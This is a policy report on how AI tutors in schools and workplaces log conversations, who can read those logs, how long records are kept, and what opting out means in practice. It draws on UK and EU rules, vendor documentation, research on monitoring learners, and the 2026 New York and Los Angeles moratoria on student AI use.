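Only the English text clearly calls for logging the words of the conversation. It also says the log should be used to report to teachers how long each learner used the product and how often learners asked it to do their thinking for them. For personal and emotional exchanges, teachers should see the level and nature of the engagement but not the messages. The logging clause covers only prompts and responses, so a product could meet it without storing a rejected draft, a prompt version or a reviewer's decision.

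Under the same standards, products should also store only the minimum data needed for monitoring and safeguarding, and use it for nothing else. The standards set no retention period, so one supplier could delete conversations after two weeks and another could keep them for years, and both could claim to follow the guidance. The Department for Education has also removed a sentence from the January 2025 version that allowed a separate product, working on top of the AI tool, to do the logging. On a plain reading, the assistant itself now has to do it, although the standards allow a separate layer for safety features in general.

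In the EU, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring of the product once it is on sale, and let the institution monitor the system's operation. Only remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, has a list of compulsory fields, which include the start and end of each use and the identity of the people who verified the results. An AI that marks exams has no compulsory fields, so its developer has to decide which events are relevant.

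Article 19 requires the provider to keep these logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* places the same duty on the institution. Each duty covers only the logs that party controls, and data protection law can override the minimum. The amending regulation postponed these duties but did not change the retention rule. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the changes in the Act's text, has the same six-month minimum in both articles. It also includes Article 21, which lets an authority demand access to logs the provider controls.

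Six months is short compared with a school year. If a pupil receives a wrong explanation on 1 September, a company that keeps logs for exactly 180 days can delete the record on 28 February, before a summer exam reveals the misunderstanding. For a grade, the Act's "appropriate period" arguably lasts at least until the deadline for appeals has passed. The Act also requires providers to keep a system's technical documentation for ten years. An investigator in the third year could therefore still find out how the grading system was supposed to work, even though the record of how it graded a particular essay had been deleted.

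B4's protection against changes also has a gap. The agreement's clause stops standard users from modifying the log but does not mention administrators, who are best placed to rewrite it. It does not require a hash chain or an outside copy. The agreement gives the right to query the log to the academy by name, so a district that adopts its protections should make sure its own contract gives it the same right.

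### When no conversation text is left

A more serious limitation of the academy's agreement is that the prompts and outputs may be gone by the time someone investigates bad advice. Addendum A, which covers only the academy's own use of a product, states that the academy intends this session data to disappear at the end of each session, unless it has chosen a longer period for a specific educational purpose. Addendum B requires access logs to be kept for at least 180 days.

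A company can keep a record of who opened a conversation after deleting the conversation, so the two addenda do not strictly contradict each other, but together they have an odd result. Suppose a teacher on one of the academy's courses gets dangerous advice on Monday and reports it on Wednesday. The academy could query the access log and learn that no company employee had opened the session, but nobody could find out what the assistant had written. B4 promises enough detail "to reconstruct a complete audit trail", and many readers would expect that to include the advice itself.

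Districts have more control over retention, because the company must follow the setting each customer selects. The company may also keep some data longer for safety investigations, so a conversation that raised a self-harm alert might be kept after one about fractions has been deleted.

Zero data retention has no such setting. The company does not store or log prompts or answers beyond the session, and the academy alone is responsible for any records it needs. The academy must acknowledge this in writing, on a form that also states that it has built its own secure logging system where it requires records. In practice, the academy would have to copy each message as it passes, for example by sending all traffic through its own server, which saves the text before forwarding it to the model.

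Under zero data retention, a company cannot leak conversations or train a model on them later, because it never stored them. But someone else has to store them if anyone is to check the tutor's work, and a small school may protect them less well than a large software company would. The setting applies to one company at a time, so a tutoring platform can keep full records under its contract with the school while the developer of the underlying model keeps none. This leaves one copy instead of two and seems the better arrangement for a product with human reviewers. A school needs to ask each company separately, because the model developer's promise of zero retention does not cover the platform.

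### What Google and Microsoft let administrators export

Google and Microsoft, which supply the office software in many schools, both let administrators retrieve some AI conversations. The button the pupil pressed strongly affects what administrators can retrieve.

Education administrators can use Vault, Google's archive for legal and administrative searches, to search prompts and responses in the Gemini chatbot app by user and date and to export the conversations as XML, a format that other software can read (Google, 2025). Google's *Use Vault to search Gemini app* describes Vault as a product for administrators and legal personnel, not class teachers. Schools can also set retention rules and legal holds for these conversations. According to *Google Vault now supports retention rules and litigation holds for Gemini app*, these rules override any user setting and are available in all three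 main education editions, including the free one, Education Fundamentals.

Gemini features inside other programs can leave less for a school to review than the Gemini app does. When a pupil uses "Help me write" in Gmail, Google doesn't retain the prompt or response. Google's *Gemini for Workspace log events* shows that administrators can still search for events, such as a pupil using Gemini to generate or summarise text in Google Docs. If a parent complains about a pupil's exchange with Gemini, the school may be able to read it if the pupil used the Gemini app, but may learn only that the pupil used Gemini if the exchange took place through a writing feature.

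The analysis tools also vary by edition. Google (2025) gives every Workspace customer its basic audit and investigation tool, but among the education editions only Standard and Plus include the more powerful security investigation tool. Schools on those two editions can also send Gemini's audit logs to BigQuery, Google's service for analysing large data sets (Google, *Export Gemini Audit logs to BigQuery*, 2025). A school on the free edition can still preserve conversations in the Gemini app, but it has fewer ways to look for patterns across thousands of events.

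Microsoft separates the event from the text more thoroughly. According to its documentation, its audit log automatically records who used Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, when and where they used it, and which files Copilot drew on. These files correspond roughly to the "retrieved material" field in the sample record. The log also records administrators' changes to Copilot's settings, so a school could see who switched on a feature and when. Microsoft includes these logs in its standard audit service and keeps them for 180 days by default, which is also the minimum in the academy's agreement. However, that agreement excludes general-purpose workplace assistants, so it may not apply to Copilot in Word.

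Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether the audit log contains the conversation. One guide, parts of which are out of date, states that auditing does not record prompts or responses and directs administrators to eDiscovery, Microsoft's legal search tool. Another page describes prompts and responses as "captured" in the audit log. Most likely, the log records that a prompt occurred, while the text is stored elsewhere and other tools retrieve it. For assistants that customers build in Copilot Studio, Microsoft writes that its security software "attempts to retrieve" the chat text for an event, which suggests that it does not always succeed. An administrator could find out whether a particular school's log contains the text by entering a test prompt and searching the log for it.

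Microsoft also offers a way to export the text in bulk. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Launches the Copilot Interaction Export API* (2025) reports that each exported record identifies the program, labels the entry as a user's prompt or an AI response, includes the text of prompts that users typed, and lists any files involved. Copilot follows the school's own retention policies for that text, according to Microsoft's guide for school leaders, *The Future of Learning Starts with Trust*. The text and the audit log's record of events can therefore expire at different times. If a district deletes conversations after 30 days and leaves the audit log at its default, then for the next 150 days it can prove that a pupil used Copilot but not what Copilot wrote.

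Gemini and Copilot normally answer the learner directly, so there is no tutor's decision to log. If a school uses a product in which reviewers approve answers before learners see them, it has to get the drafts and the reviewers' edits from the company that runs the review.

### Shared formats for learning records

An export is easier to check, and to move to another supplier, if different products describe events in the same way. Two education standards are designed for this. xAPI, the Experience API, records each event as a statement with an actor, a verb and an object, such as "L-7f3a answered question 812", and software can add a result and a time. It suits an append-only log because stored statements are never changed, and software withdraws one by adding a second statement that voids it. Caliper, from the education technology consortium 1EdTech, has a similar structure and provides ready-made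 vocabularies for activities such as reading, taking a test and grading.

Both standards were designed for courses and quizzes, not language models. Developers can add their own fields to store a draft, a prompt version or a filter score, but two products may well give these fields different names. A vendor's claim that its product supports xAPI therefore doesn't guarantee that a reviewer's edits will appear in the export. The academy's agreement calls for standard, machine-readable formats and lists JSON, CSV and PDF as examples. A PDF is easy to read in a meeting with a parent, but it is poorly suited to searching ten thousand conversations for the same mistake.

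ISO/IEC 24970, a standard specifically for AI logs, was still a draft in 2025. The ISO certificate in the academy's agreement is for ISO 42001, which covers how a company manages its AI systems in general and does not specify which fields a log must contain. Microsoft aims to obtain this certificate for its education products by the end of 2027.

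## Who reads the logs, and how monitoring affects learners

Administrators search an archive such as Vault when something has gone wrong, but teachers and parents can often read a learner's chats at any time, without needing a reason.

According to Oxford University Press' *Can I access previous conversations in the AI Study Assistant?*, a help page last reviewed in May 2026, students can reopen their own chats, and instructors can open the full history of every student on their course. Oxford University Press also promises that nobody outside the course can connect a message to an individual. But many students would rather have a stranger read their chats than the lecturer who marks their essays.

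Parents can open their child's Khanmigo chats at any time through a dashboard, and a teacher and a school administrator may be able to see them too. Khan Academy tells every child with access that these adults can see the chats. A pupil who is happy for a teacher to see a question about fractions may not want a father to see one about being gay, but Khan Academy mentions no way for the child to choose which adults can see a chat.

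A notice like this lists who can read learners' chats, but not who actually reads them or how often. A teacher with 150 pupils may open a chat twice a year or every evening. Learners would also need to know what prompts someone to open a conversation and how long it stays available.

Parents seem to know less than their children about school monitoring in general. Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee (2025) report in *Hand in Hand* that 89% of US teachers and 87% of high-school students say their school monitors students' online activity, compared with 50% of parents. They surveyed 806 teachers, 1,018 parents and 1,030 students for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit that campaigns for civil rights in the use of technology.

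### More conversations than anyone can read

In one introductory programming course, 22 students had 230 sessions with an AI tutor. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each session would need about 19 hours to read them all. At the same rate of use, a course of 250 students would produce about 2,600 sessions, which would take more than 200 hours to read.

In *Using chatbot answer student questions*, Benzacar describes a finance course of about that size at Queen's University in Canada. She looks at the queries to her course chatbot to find out what students don't understand but don't ask her about. She doesn't need names for that, and a list of the most common questions might be nearly as useful as the queries themselves.

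The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026* calls for AI systems that let teachers monitor pupils' conversations. For most teachers, this is realistic only if it takes minutes. Colleague AI, a US classroom platform, lets teachers read the full chats and offers two shorter views. A button above each conversation opens a summary, as Colleague AI's *Research & Development Update* explains, and a separate report lists the most common questions and mistakes.

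*AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025) describes a seven-week pilot of the platform with 21 teachers and more than 600 pupils in Washington State. In interviews, teachers consistently said the list of common questions was the most valuable part of the class report.

### A dashboard without transcripts

*Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (Ma, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes MRDash, a prototype that hides the transcripts from the teacher and works on one help-seeking session at a time.

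The student talks to a tutoring AI inside the university's learning system. A filter removes sensitive information before the software stores the messages. When the session ends, a second AI sorts the student's prompts into planning (understanding the task and choosing an approach), monitoring (checking progress and fixing bugs) and optimisation (improving a solution). It then writes a short summary and lists possible risks, such as relying on direct answers.

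The instructor first sees a class overview, with an at-risk indicator, and a list of students and their session counts. Opening a session shows the number of messages, the mix of prompt types, the summary, and any risks with brief follow-up notes. If a student pasted in the same error message four times, the instructor might see a session classified as mostly monitoring, a summary sentence about an infinite loop, and a warning about over-reliance, but would not see the student's words.

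Ma and colleagues tested MRDash in a three-hour workshop with six instructors and eight students, using the 230 pseudonymized programming sessions. After using MRDash for about half an hour, the participants rated it on a five-point scale.

| | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Instructors: saves time | 4.67 |
| Instructors: easy to understand | 4.50 |
| Instructors: useful | 4.50 |
| Instructors: acceptable for privacy | 4.17 |
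| Instructors: trustworthy | 4.00 |
| Students: willing to receive such summaries | 4.38 |
| Students: comfortable with what it shows | 4.25 |
| Students: helpful for learning | 4.00 |

These ratings are encouraging for a first prototype, but the trust rating is weak evidence of accuracy because the instructors could not see the transcripts and could judge only whether a summary sounded plausible. The paper does not say that any of the eight students had belonged to the class, and people are more comfortable with a display of someone else's chats than of their own. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they did not observe MRDash in a running course and so cannot tell whether it would make students ask for less help.

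In the written comments, one instructor wanted the option to inspect the details for at-risk students, and another suggested letting students decide how much teachers see. Students were generally willing to share which concepts they had asked about, but one wanted to keep wrong hypotheses private and another did not want instructors to see how many questions they had asked. MRDash hides the message text but still shows the number of messages in each session, which a learner might find embarrassing.

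The filtered conversations stay in a database, where an administrator or an intruder might still reach them. MRDash does protect a student's privacy from the instructor, which matters a good deal in a class of 22.

### What a summary can miss or invent

The Colleague AI pilot tested accuracy, because its teachers could compare each summary with the conversation. They reviewed more than 140 summaries and found no faults in half of them. About 90% were easy to understand, but only about two-thirds were fully accurate, and a similar share were complete. Most of the problems were minor, though four of the nine people who wrote the study work for the company. Since a clear summary could still be inaccurate, teachers cannot rely on awkward wording to spot errors.

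The summaries had trouble with very short messages, off-topic ones and pupils who were frustrated with the AI. Some curious pupils spent their time testing what the AI could do, and the reports on individual pupils tended to describe them as less engaged and in need of extra academic support. A teacher who knows such a pupil will recognise the mistake, but a new teacher may not.

A summary's omissions can be worse than its mistakes. Suppose a pupil writes, "is it 5/6? dad says im too thick for this". The summary "checked an answer about adding fractions" would be accurate but leave out what a teacher most needs to know. In a design like MRDash's, the privacy filter might remove the remark before the second AI could summarise it, so any check for signs of distress has to run before the filter.

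*Designing Gaze Analytics for ELA Instruction* (2025) examines AI-written reports based on pupils' eye movements and test results. Teachers liked the structure of the reports but worried about factual accuracy when they could not check the AI's claims against the raw data.

Linking each claim in a summary to the messages behind it would probably be the most practical arrangement. A teacher could then check "asked for the answer three times" in a few seconds without reading the rest of the chat. The school also has to keep the transcript as long as the summary. If it deletes chats after a month but keeps summaries for years, pupils and teachers will have no evidence for contesting or defending a label such as "relies too much on AI".

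### Whether learners ask less when somebody can look

Many learners say monitoring bothers them. In CDT's *Hidden Harms* (2022), about half of students said they were not comfortable expressing their true thoughts and feelings online when they knew they were being monitored. More than six in ten students with a learning difference or physical disability felt this way. The question was about school monitoring in general and was asked before AI tutors were common.

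Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Help Me, But Don't Track Me*, surveyed 330 pupils in grades 7 to 11 at three Chinese secondary schools about what data an AI tutor could use to help them with mathematics.

| Data the AI tutor could use | Pupils willing |
|---|---|
| Steps in solving a problem | 74.5% |
| Common types of mistake | 73.0% |
| How long they have been stuck | 55.2% |
| Whether they are paying attention | 34.8% |

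Only 8.5% were unwilling to share any of these. So most pupils would accept a record of their mistakes if it helped the tutor teach them, but Li and colleagues did not ask whether pupils would let a teacher or parent read it too. Pupils may mention privacy less often when they aren't given a list to choose from. In *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025), 4 of 36 pupils raised concerns about where their text was stored and who could see it.

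It probably matters to learners whether others can see their chats, because privacy is part of what makes a chatbot attractive. University students in focus groups reported in Route Fifty's *University students feel ‘anxious, confused and distrustful’ about AI in the classroom* (2025) liked that a chatbot would not judge them. Some found it less intimidating than visiting a professor during office hours.

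Looby and colleagues (2023) describe two studies that Stuart Karabenick and John Knapp published in 1988. One found that the students who struggled most were less likely to seek help than those who struggled moderately. In the other, students chose between help from a person and automated help from a computer, and the researchers stressed the role of privacy when failure was likely. If that still holds, letting teachers read the chats might discourage the students who most need help from asking for it.

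Computing students interviewed for *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) overwhelmingly described hiding their AI use from classmates and instructors, and one switched browser tabs when a professor walked past. These accounts come closer to showing actual behaviour than survey answers do, but they are self-reported and concern being seen to use AI at all.

What learners say they will do can be a poor guide to what they do. In *Changes in Help-Seeking Strategies Predict unaided Performance during AI-based Mathematical Learning* (2026), 112 students stated in advance what they would use an AI mathematics tutor for. Their stated purposes matched their actual requests 32.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% expected by chance. Students might likewise expect to feel watched but soon forget about the log, or say they don't care about it but stop asking basic questions.

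No published experiment seems to have measured this directly. Researchers could do so fairly easily by giving two groups the same tutor, telling only one group that the teacher will read the chats, and comparing what they ask. They would need to look at which questions disappeared as well as how many, because some might be requests to do the homework. They would also need to compare how both groups did on a later test without AI.

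### When an employer is watching

One experiment with adult workers comes close to testing how monitoring affects learners. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 US freelancers for a half-hour job sorting images. Workers gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. An evaluator's ratings would help decide which 30% were offered the job again at double the pay.

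The evaluator saw every worker's final accuracy. For some workers, chosen at random, the evaluator also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

| | AI use hidden from evaluator | AI use visible to evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose AI use was visible to an evaluator relied on the AI less and did worse, even though they knew the evaluator had been told to consider only how accurate they would be next time. They also spent about two seconds longer on each first answer but got no more of them right. Assuring the evaluator that the workers had a good track record, and telling the workers about that assurance, did not help.

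Their fear was realistic. When Almog later asked rehired workers to rate one another, they marked each other down slightly more for using the AI's advice three extra times than for getting one answer wrong.

The experiment involved paid work, not training, and the AI recommended answers instead of teaching. The evaluator could see mistakes in both groups, so the experiment measures the effect of letting an employer see people relying on AI, not the effect of letting it see their errors. A log from a training course could show both. The effect might be larger for a trainee who will work under the same manager for years, or smaller because people expect beginners to need help. No comparable study of employees using an AI training assistant seems to exist.

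For now, employers could reasonably show managers who has completed a course and passed the test, and let only the trainer see the questions learners ask while practising. A trainee electrician should be able to ask the assistant which wire is live without worrying that the question will come up at the annual review.

### Complete records and lasting profiles

Safeguarding staff have good reasons to want named, complete records. Someone who receives an alert at nine in the evening needs to know which family to phone. They may need the previous ten messages to recognise a joke, or the previous two months to notice that a pupil has been writing later and later at night. A summary such as "expressed frustration" is not much use to them. If a child comes to harm, the school will also have to explain what it knew.

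Privacy objections also cover what a tutoring system can infer about students. CoSN's *Your AI Tutoring Vendor Is Building a Psych Profile of Every Student*, an article from an association of school technology leaders, summarises a 2026 paper by Angelina Deniaga and Charles Fadel. They argue that a system can infer anxiety from hesitation, repeated changes of answer or avoidance of a topic, without asking about it. A label that an algorithm gives a child at nine could shape teachers' expectations and admissions decisions for years, even if the company obeys every privacy law and nobody steals the data.

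CoSN therefore wants districts to ask what a product may infer about pupils as well as what it collects. Its questions for vendors include how long they keep these inferences and what happens to them if the company is sold. The article cites no case of a tutoring profile harming a pupil, so such harm is a plausible risk rather than a documented pattern. The Colleague AI pilot does show how easily a profile can be wrong.

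Schools already use other student data in ways that make the worry more concrete. In the 2025 CDT survey, 61% of teachers said their school used student data for predictions such as who might drop out or was ready for college. One in five said their school or district analysed it to predict who was more likely to commit a crime or an act of violence. Laird and colleagues also found that 17% of teachers reported sharing data such as grades, attendance and discipline records with immigration enforcement, and 23% reported a large-scale data breach during the school year. These figures come from teachers' accounts rather than audits. The questions were not about tutor chats, but a year of those chats would reveal far more about a student than an attendance record.

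A school or employer may also have to hand over its logs for a court case, a use the learner would not have expected. Depending on local law, a parent's lawyer in a custody case might ask for a child's late-night messages to a tutor, and a company's opponents in a lawsuit over an accident might ask for a trainee's wrong answers.

The two sides conflict most directly over emotions. CoSN's article recommends never entering observations about a pupil's emotional state or anxiety into a digital system. Under the Department for Education's standards for England, products should detect signs of distress and alert someone. A school cannot fully follow both. It could let software raise an alert, have a person deal with it, and keep the inference out of the pupil's learning profile. The safeguarding record would remain, but the mathematics tutoring software would not retain an anxiety score into the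 next school year.

Even a complete log records only what learners choose to type into the assistant. A pupil with a private question can ask an unmonitored chatbot on a phone, where neither the teacher nor the safeguarding lead will see it. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, but it weakens the assumption that a school always learns more by collecting more data.

### Four compromises

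Schools and employers can limit who reads a chat, when, and for how long. The arrangements below can work together, and each has a fairly predictable weakness.

| Arrangement | What it does for the learner | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Role-based access: each person sees only what their job requires | Keeps out curious colleagues and distant managers | The reader whom the learner fears may have the right job |
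| Summaries by default, with transcripts opened only for a stated reason | Keeps most wrong guesses and personal remarks private | Staff type "concern" every time and nobody checks |
| Short retention | Leaves less to steal, demand or build a profile from | Evidence for a late complaint or a slow decline disappears |
| A private practice space with an exception for emergencies | Lets learners ask basic questions unobserved | A false alarm exposes a harmless conversation |

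Role-based access is the least controversial, but it doesn't help a student who is embarrassed in front of their own lecturer. Showing lecturers summaries by default would help that student more, especially if lecturers have to give a reason before opening a transcript and somebody else reviews those reasons each term. England's standards already take a similar approach to personal and emotional exchanges.

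Some rules and contracts set a minimum time for keeping logs. Copies can also outlast the logs, because automatic deletion does not remove a chat that a teacher has pasted into an email. A school could keep routine practice chats for a few weeks and move the few needed for safeguarding or complaints to a separate file, where a named person decides how long to keep them.

Exemptions can also depend on what the work is for. Student journalists in Lawrence, Kansas, persuaded their school to exclude their files from Gaggle's monitoring, according to the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University. They argued that monitoring would discourage critical reporting on the district's staff. A similar argument, that people learn better when they can be wrong in private, could justify exempting a space for practice questions.

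Such a space needs an honest notice, such as "Your teacher can't read this chat. If it suggests that someone is in danger, the safeguarding lead will read it." "Nobody can read this" would be false if a self-harm alert lets staff read the conversation. If the alert was a false alarm, the school should tell the pupil which staff read the conversation and delete the copy that the alert created.

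## Ways to opt out, and what happens to those who do

A pupil who doesn't want staff to read a chat may decide not to start one. Schools and companies would call that opting out, but they also use the term for several other choices. If a father writes to the school, "We opt out of the AI", he may think he has chosen all of the following, but the administrator could do just one of them: block his daughter's access to the maths tutor, switch off its memory of her, ask the company not to train models on her conversations, have a teacher mark her essays unaided, or remove the tool from her whole year group.

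| Choice | Who usually holds the switch | Usual default | What changes technically | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not using the assistant | The learner if it is optional, otherwise the teacher or institution | In use once the institution has deployed it | The model receives none of the learner's messages | Earlier conversations, and any marks based on them |
| Using it without memory | The institution, and in some products the learner | Varies by product | The software stops adding saved facts to the prompt | Replies that the memory has already shaped |
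| Keeping data out of training | The company, under its contract or an account setting | Excluded under many school contracts, often included in free personal accounts | The company leaves the conversations out of its training data | A model that has already learned from them |
| Asking for a human decision | The learner or parent, through the institution | The learner usually has to ask | A person makes the decision | Months already spent in the wrong group |
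| Switching a feature off for everyone | The institution's administrator | Depends on the product, and can change overnight | The feature disappears from every account in the group | Work already done with it, and data the company already holds |

A tutor's memory is usually text. If a pupil mentions that she has dyslexia, the software may save that fact and add it to the system prompt the next time she logs in. Erasing the saved fact stops the tutor from taking it into account, but the conversation in which she mentioned it stays in the interaction log until someone deletes that too. A tutor can still be useful with memory turned off, since LearnLM helped pupils in its trial without it.

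Opting out of training works best before the data has been used. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model slightly with each batch of examples, so the model has no separate entry for one pupil that an engineer could delete. A company can leave her conversations out of its next training run, but the only sure way to remove their influence from an existing model is to retrain it without them. School contracts often specify in advance whether pupils' data can be used for training. Google said in 2025 that it would not train its models on data from education users, according to PhoneArena's *Google's latest AI rollout targets students and teachers in surprising ways*. A pupil who pastes homework into a free personal account may not have that protection.

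Asking for a human decision helps less if the person deciding has already seen the AI's answer. The teachers in the Greek grading experiment did not fully correct a wrong mark once they had seen it. A student who asks for a human marker should therefore get one who hasn't seen the AI's mark.

An administrator can turn off an AI service without removing AI from a school's classrooms. According to Google's instructions, pupils under 18 get AI features in Google Classroom, its system for setting and collecting work, if an administrator turns on Gemini in Classroom and at least one of two other services, the Gemini app and Gemini Notebook. If a school has all three on and turns off only the app, these pupils would still get the features.

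### What happens to families who don't reply

Under an opt-out, a learner takes part unless somebody objects, while opt-in consent requires somebody to agree first. Suppose a school writes to 1,000 families about an AI tutor, and 200 reply in favour, 100 reply against and 700 don't reply. Under an opt-out, 900 children use the tutor, compared with 200 under opt-in consent. The families' opinions are the same in both cases, but the default determines whether the 700 children whose families didn't reply use the tutor.

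Some of the 700 will be content, some will be too busy to answer, and some won't be able to read the letter. Opt-in consent protects those who would have objected if they had understood. But it also excludes children whose parents rarely return forms, and some of those children may have nobody at home who can help with fractions.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) is the main US privacy law for children under 13. A commercial online service aimed at these children must get verifiable consent from a parent before collecting a child's personal information, and the parent can later see the information and have it deleted. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, has long accepted a school's consent in place of a parent's if the company uses the data only for the school's educational purposes, so a parent may never see a consent form.

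The National Academy for AI Instruction's agreement with AI companies divides responsibility for consent between schools and companies. If a company handles data on a school's behalf, as Microsoft does, the school must obtain any consent the law requires or choose which products to disable. The company must give the school a way to record which pupils under 13 have consent. If 25 of the 28 nine-year-olds in a class have it, the school can use that record to keep the other three off the tutor, but their teacher still has to find them another activity.

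Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data. If a company relies on consent to offer an online service directly to a child under 16, a parent must authorise that consent. Countries can set a lower age limit, down to 13. Consent must be freely given and as easy to withdraw as to give. Withdrawing it does not make earlier use of the data unlawful.

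State schools in Europe often avoid relying on consent to use pupils' data, because a pupil can hardly refuse a school freely. They can rely instead on their public task of providing education. A family then has a right to object, and the school must stop using the data unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows such decisions on the basis of a contract or consent, the person affected can ask for a human to step in.

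COPPA and the GDPR regulate the handling of children's data, so they offer little direct help to a parent who objects to AI as a way of teaching. Newer rules may require schools only to inform parents. UA.News' *Google ties US school search access to AI Overviews*, summarizing a Fortune article, reports that in September 2026 Florida's Board of Education gave districts until 1 July 2027 to set rules for AI and tell parents which tools their children will use.

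### The switches in the union's standard

The National Academy for AI Instruction's agreement requires companies to let a district turn their educational products on or off by grade, age and use case, with stricter settings available for children under 13. A district could, for example, let 10-year-olds use a reading coach, let 15-year-olds also get essay feedback from AI, and keep open-ended chat off for both.

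Its rules on memory go further and give the individual a choice. If a product saves anything about a pupil between sessions, the company must let the pupil see it in plain language, erase it permanently and turn memory off without losing access to the service. For younger pupils, a parent can do this through the school.

This clause comes closest to a real right of refusal because it specifies what the person keeps after refusing. There is no similar promise for switching off the product itself. The district controls that switch, so a parent who wants their child to stop using the tutor has to persuade the school.

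The agreement is also weaker on new features than on memory. A company must give notice before it activates a feature that collects new data or materially changes how the AI operates, and administrators must be able to manage the settings. On a plain reading, the company could still turn the feature on by default after giving notice, so an administrator who missed the notice would accept the feature by doing nothing.

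Keierleber reports in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* that Anthropic has since joined Microsoft in adopting the standard. Microsoft told him in December 2026 that about two dozen districts had expressed interest in adding it to their contracts, out of roughly 13,000 in the United States. Kelly Clancy, a Brooklyn mother who campaigned for a pause on AI in the city's schools, called the standard "a giant nothingburger" because it did not adequately address AI's effects on children's learning and well-being.

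### Whether a learner can really refuse

A pupil who declines an AI tutor needs another way to learn the same material, a person to ask when stuck, and an assurance that refusing won't affect their marks. If any of these is missing, the pupil is formally allowed to refuse but will probably give in and use the tutor by the second week.

Pupils who opt out of AI tutoring could get equivalent help from a human tutor, though not from a sheet of hints, but this takes staff time. In the LearnLM trial, human tutors working alone helped pupils correct mistakes about as well as tutors supervising LearnLM did, while pupils given written hints corrected far fewer.

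Opting out can lead to unintended penalties. A pupil who declines may get feedback three days later than classmates, or sit in the corridor with a worksheet while everyone else uses a laptop. A teacher may also read a refusal as a lack of effort. A fair policy would name the alternative task, promise feedback by the same date, and leave the refusal out of anything the teacher uses to decide a mark.

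A school can't tell from usage figures how many families object to an AI tutor, because a student who never opens it may only have forgotten the password. To count objections, the school has to record families' decisions separately. It should also record how many families changed their minds once they saw the alternative.

University staff report that opting out is difficult. In December 2024, the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) invited 5,000 randomly chosen members to take a survey, and about 500 replied. AAUP's *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions* concludes that faculty, staff and students lack "meaningful avenues to opt out" of AI and other educational technology. Only 15% of respondents said they had to use AI, but nearly 81% had to use systems such as the Canvas course platform or Google's office software. Parts of these systems make predictions about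 students even when the AI is nominally off. At least 95% of respondents considered meaningful opt-out policies important.

The survey's response rate was 10%, and people who already disliked the technology may have been more likely to answer. The AAUP cautions that the results may not represent its members or academic workers in general. The survey also did not include students, so its conclusion about them is based on what staff said.

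The AAUP recommends that staff and students be able to opt out without burden or harm to their working or learning conditions. It also wants lecturers to decide how to teach and assess. These principles conflict if a lecturer builds a course around an AI tutor and a student refuses to use it. A workable compromise would be to let the lecturer decide what students must be able to do by the end of the course and give students some choice over how they practise.

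A university's own opt-out may also have limited effect. In September 2025, Google added a "homework help" button to its Chrome browser that could scan a quiz on the screen and generate answers. Google paused the feature after complaints. Schools could disable it through their education accounts, but The Independent's *Google eliminates its 'cheat' button that gave AI answers to questions* reports that this did little for universities, where students often use personal devices.

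Employees usually can't freely refuse required training software. In most US states, an employer can dismiss someone for refusing a course unless a contract, a union agreement or a law on disability or religion protects them. European data protection authorities generally doubt that employees can consent freely, because employers have so much power over them. Employers therefore tend to rely on another legal ground for processing their data, which leaves employees with a right to object in some cases and no choice in others.

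In many cases, an employer could still offer a real alternative cheaply. A care worker learning hygiene rules could read the manual, put questions to a supervisor and take the same test as everyone else. If the worker passes, the employer has what it needs. The AAUP suggests writing its recommendations into faculty handbooks and collective agreements. A workplace union could do the same, so that employees don't have to negotiate alone with a manager.

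### New York and Los Angeles switch AI off

In September 2026, the two largest US school districts opted out on behalf of their pupils. On 2 September, New York City announced a one-year moratorium on student-facing generative AI, meaning tools such as chatbots that pupils themselves use to produce text or images. The moratorium covers nearly 600,000 pupils, about two-thirds of the system, from classes for two-year-olds up to eighth grade. The city also banned companion chatbots in every grade.

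The rules allow some AI for older pupils and adults. According to ConsumerAffairs' *New York City is putting the brakes on AI*, up to 50,000 high-school students can take part in five pilots, in no more than five classes per school and under a trained educator's direct supervision. Each week, students may use Quill, which helps with close reading, for up to 15 minutes and Edia, a mathematics coach, for up to 20. These short limits also make it easier to opt out, since a teacher can readily find 15 minutes of other reading.

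Complex's *NYC Bans Generative AI for Pre-K Through 8th Grade Students* reports that teachers can use approved tools to plan lessons, translate and draft messages, but not to grade, monitor behaviour or decide who moves up a grade. It also lists exceptions for assistive technology and support for pupils learning English, but these come directly after the city's new limits on screen time, so it is unclear whether they also apply to the AI ban.

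New York City banned ChatGPT from school devices and networks in 2023 and reversed the decision within months, according to Mint's *NYC Mayor Mamdani announces restrictions on the use of gen AI*. A coalition of students, parents, educators and others will assess the current pause and publish recommendations. Our Town Downtown's *School Is Back in Session With New AI Limitations* adds that the city will review all its classroom technology during the year.

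The coalition will find it hard to tell how the pause affected learning, because it applied to every child up to eighth grade at once and began alongside new limits on screen time. If reading scores rise by next summer, either change or something else could be responsible.

Los Angeles followed within days and restricted AI for more age groups. Before the new restrictions, CBS News' *Los Angeles educators, parents want more of a say* reported that the district already barred children under 13 from using AI. The district then blocked generative AI on its devices for pupils of all ages for the 2026–27 school year, though the block does not cover pupils' own phones.

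Both decisions spare individual families from having to object, and no child has to do a worksheet while the rest of the class uses the AI tool. They also take the choice away from families who want the tools. An administrator's decision covers everybody in a group, so it can be the most effective way to refuse the tools, though also the one that least reflects individual choice.

### Google ties Search to its AI features

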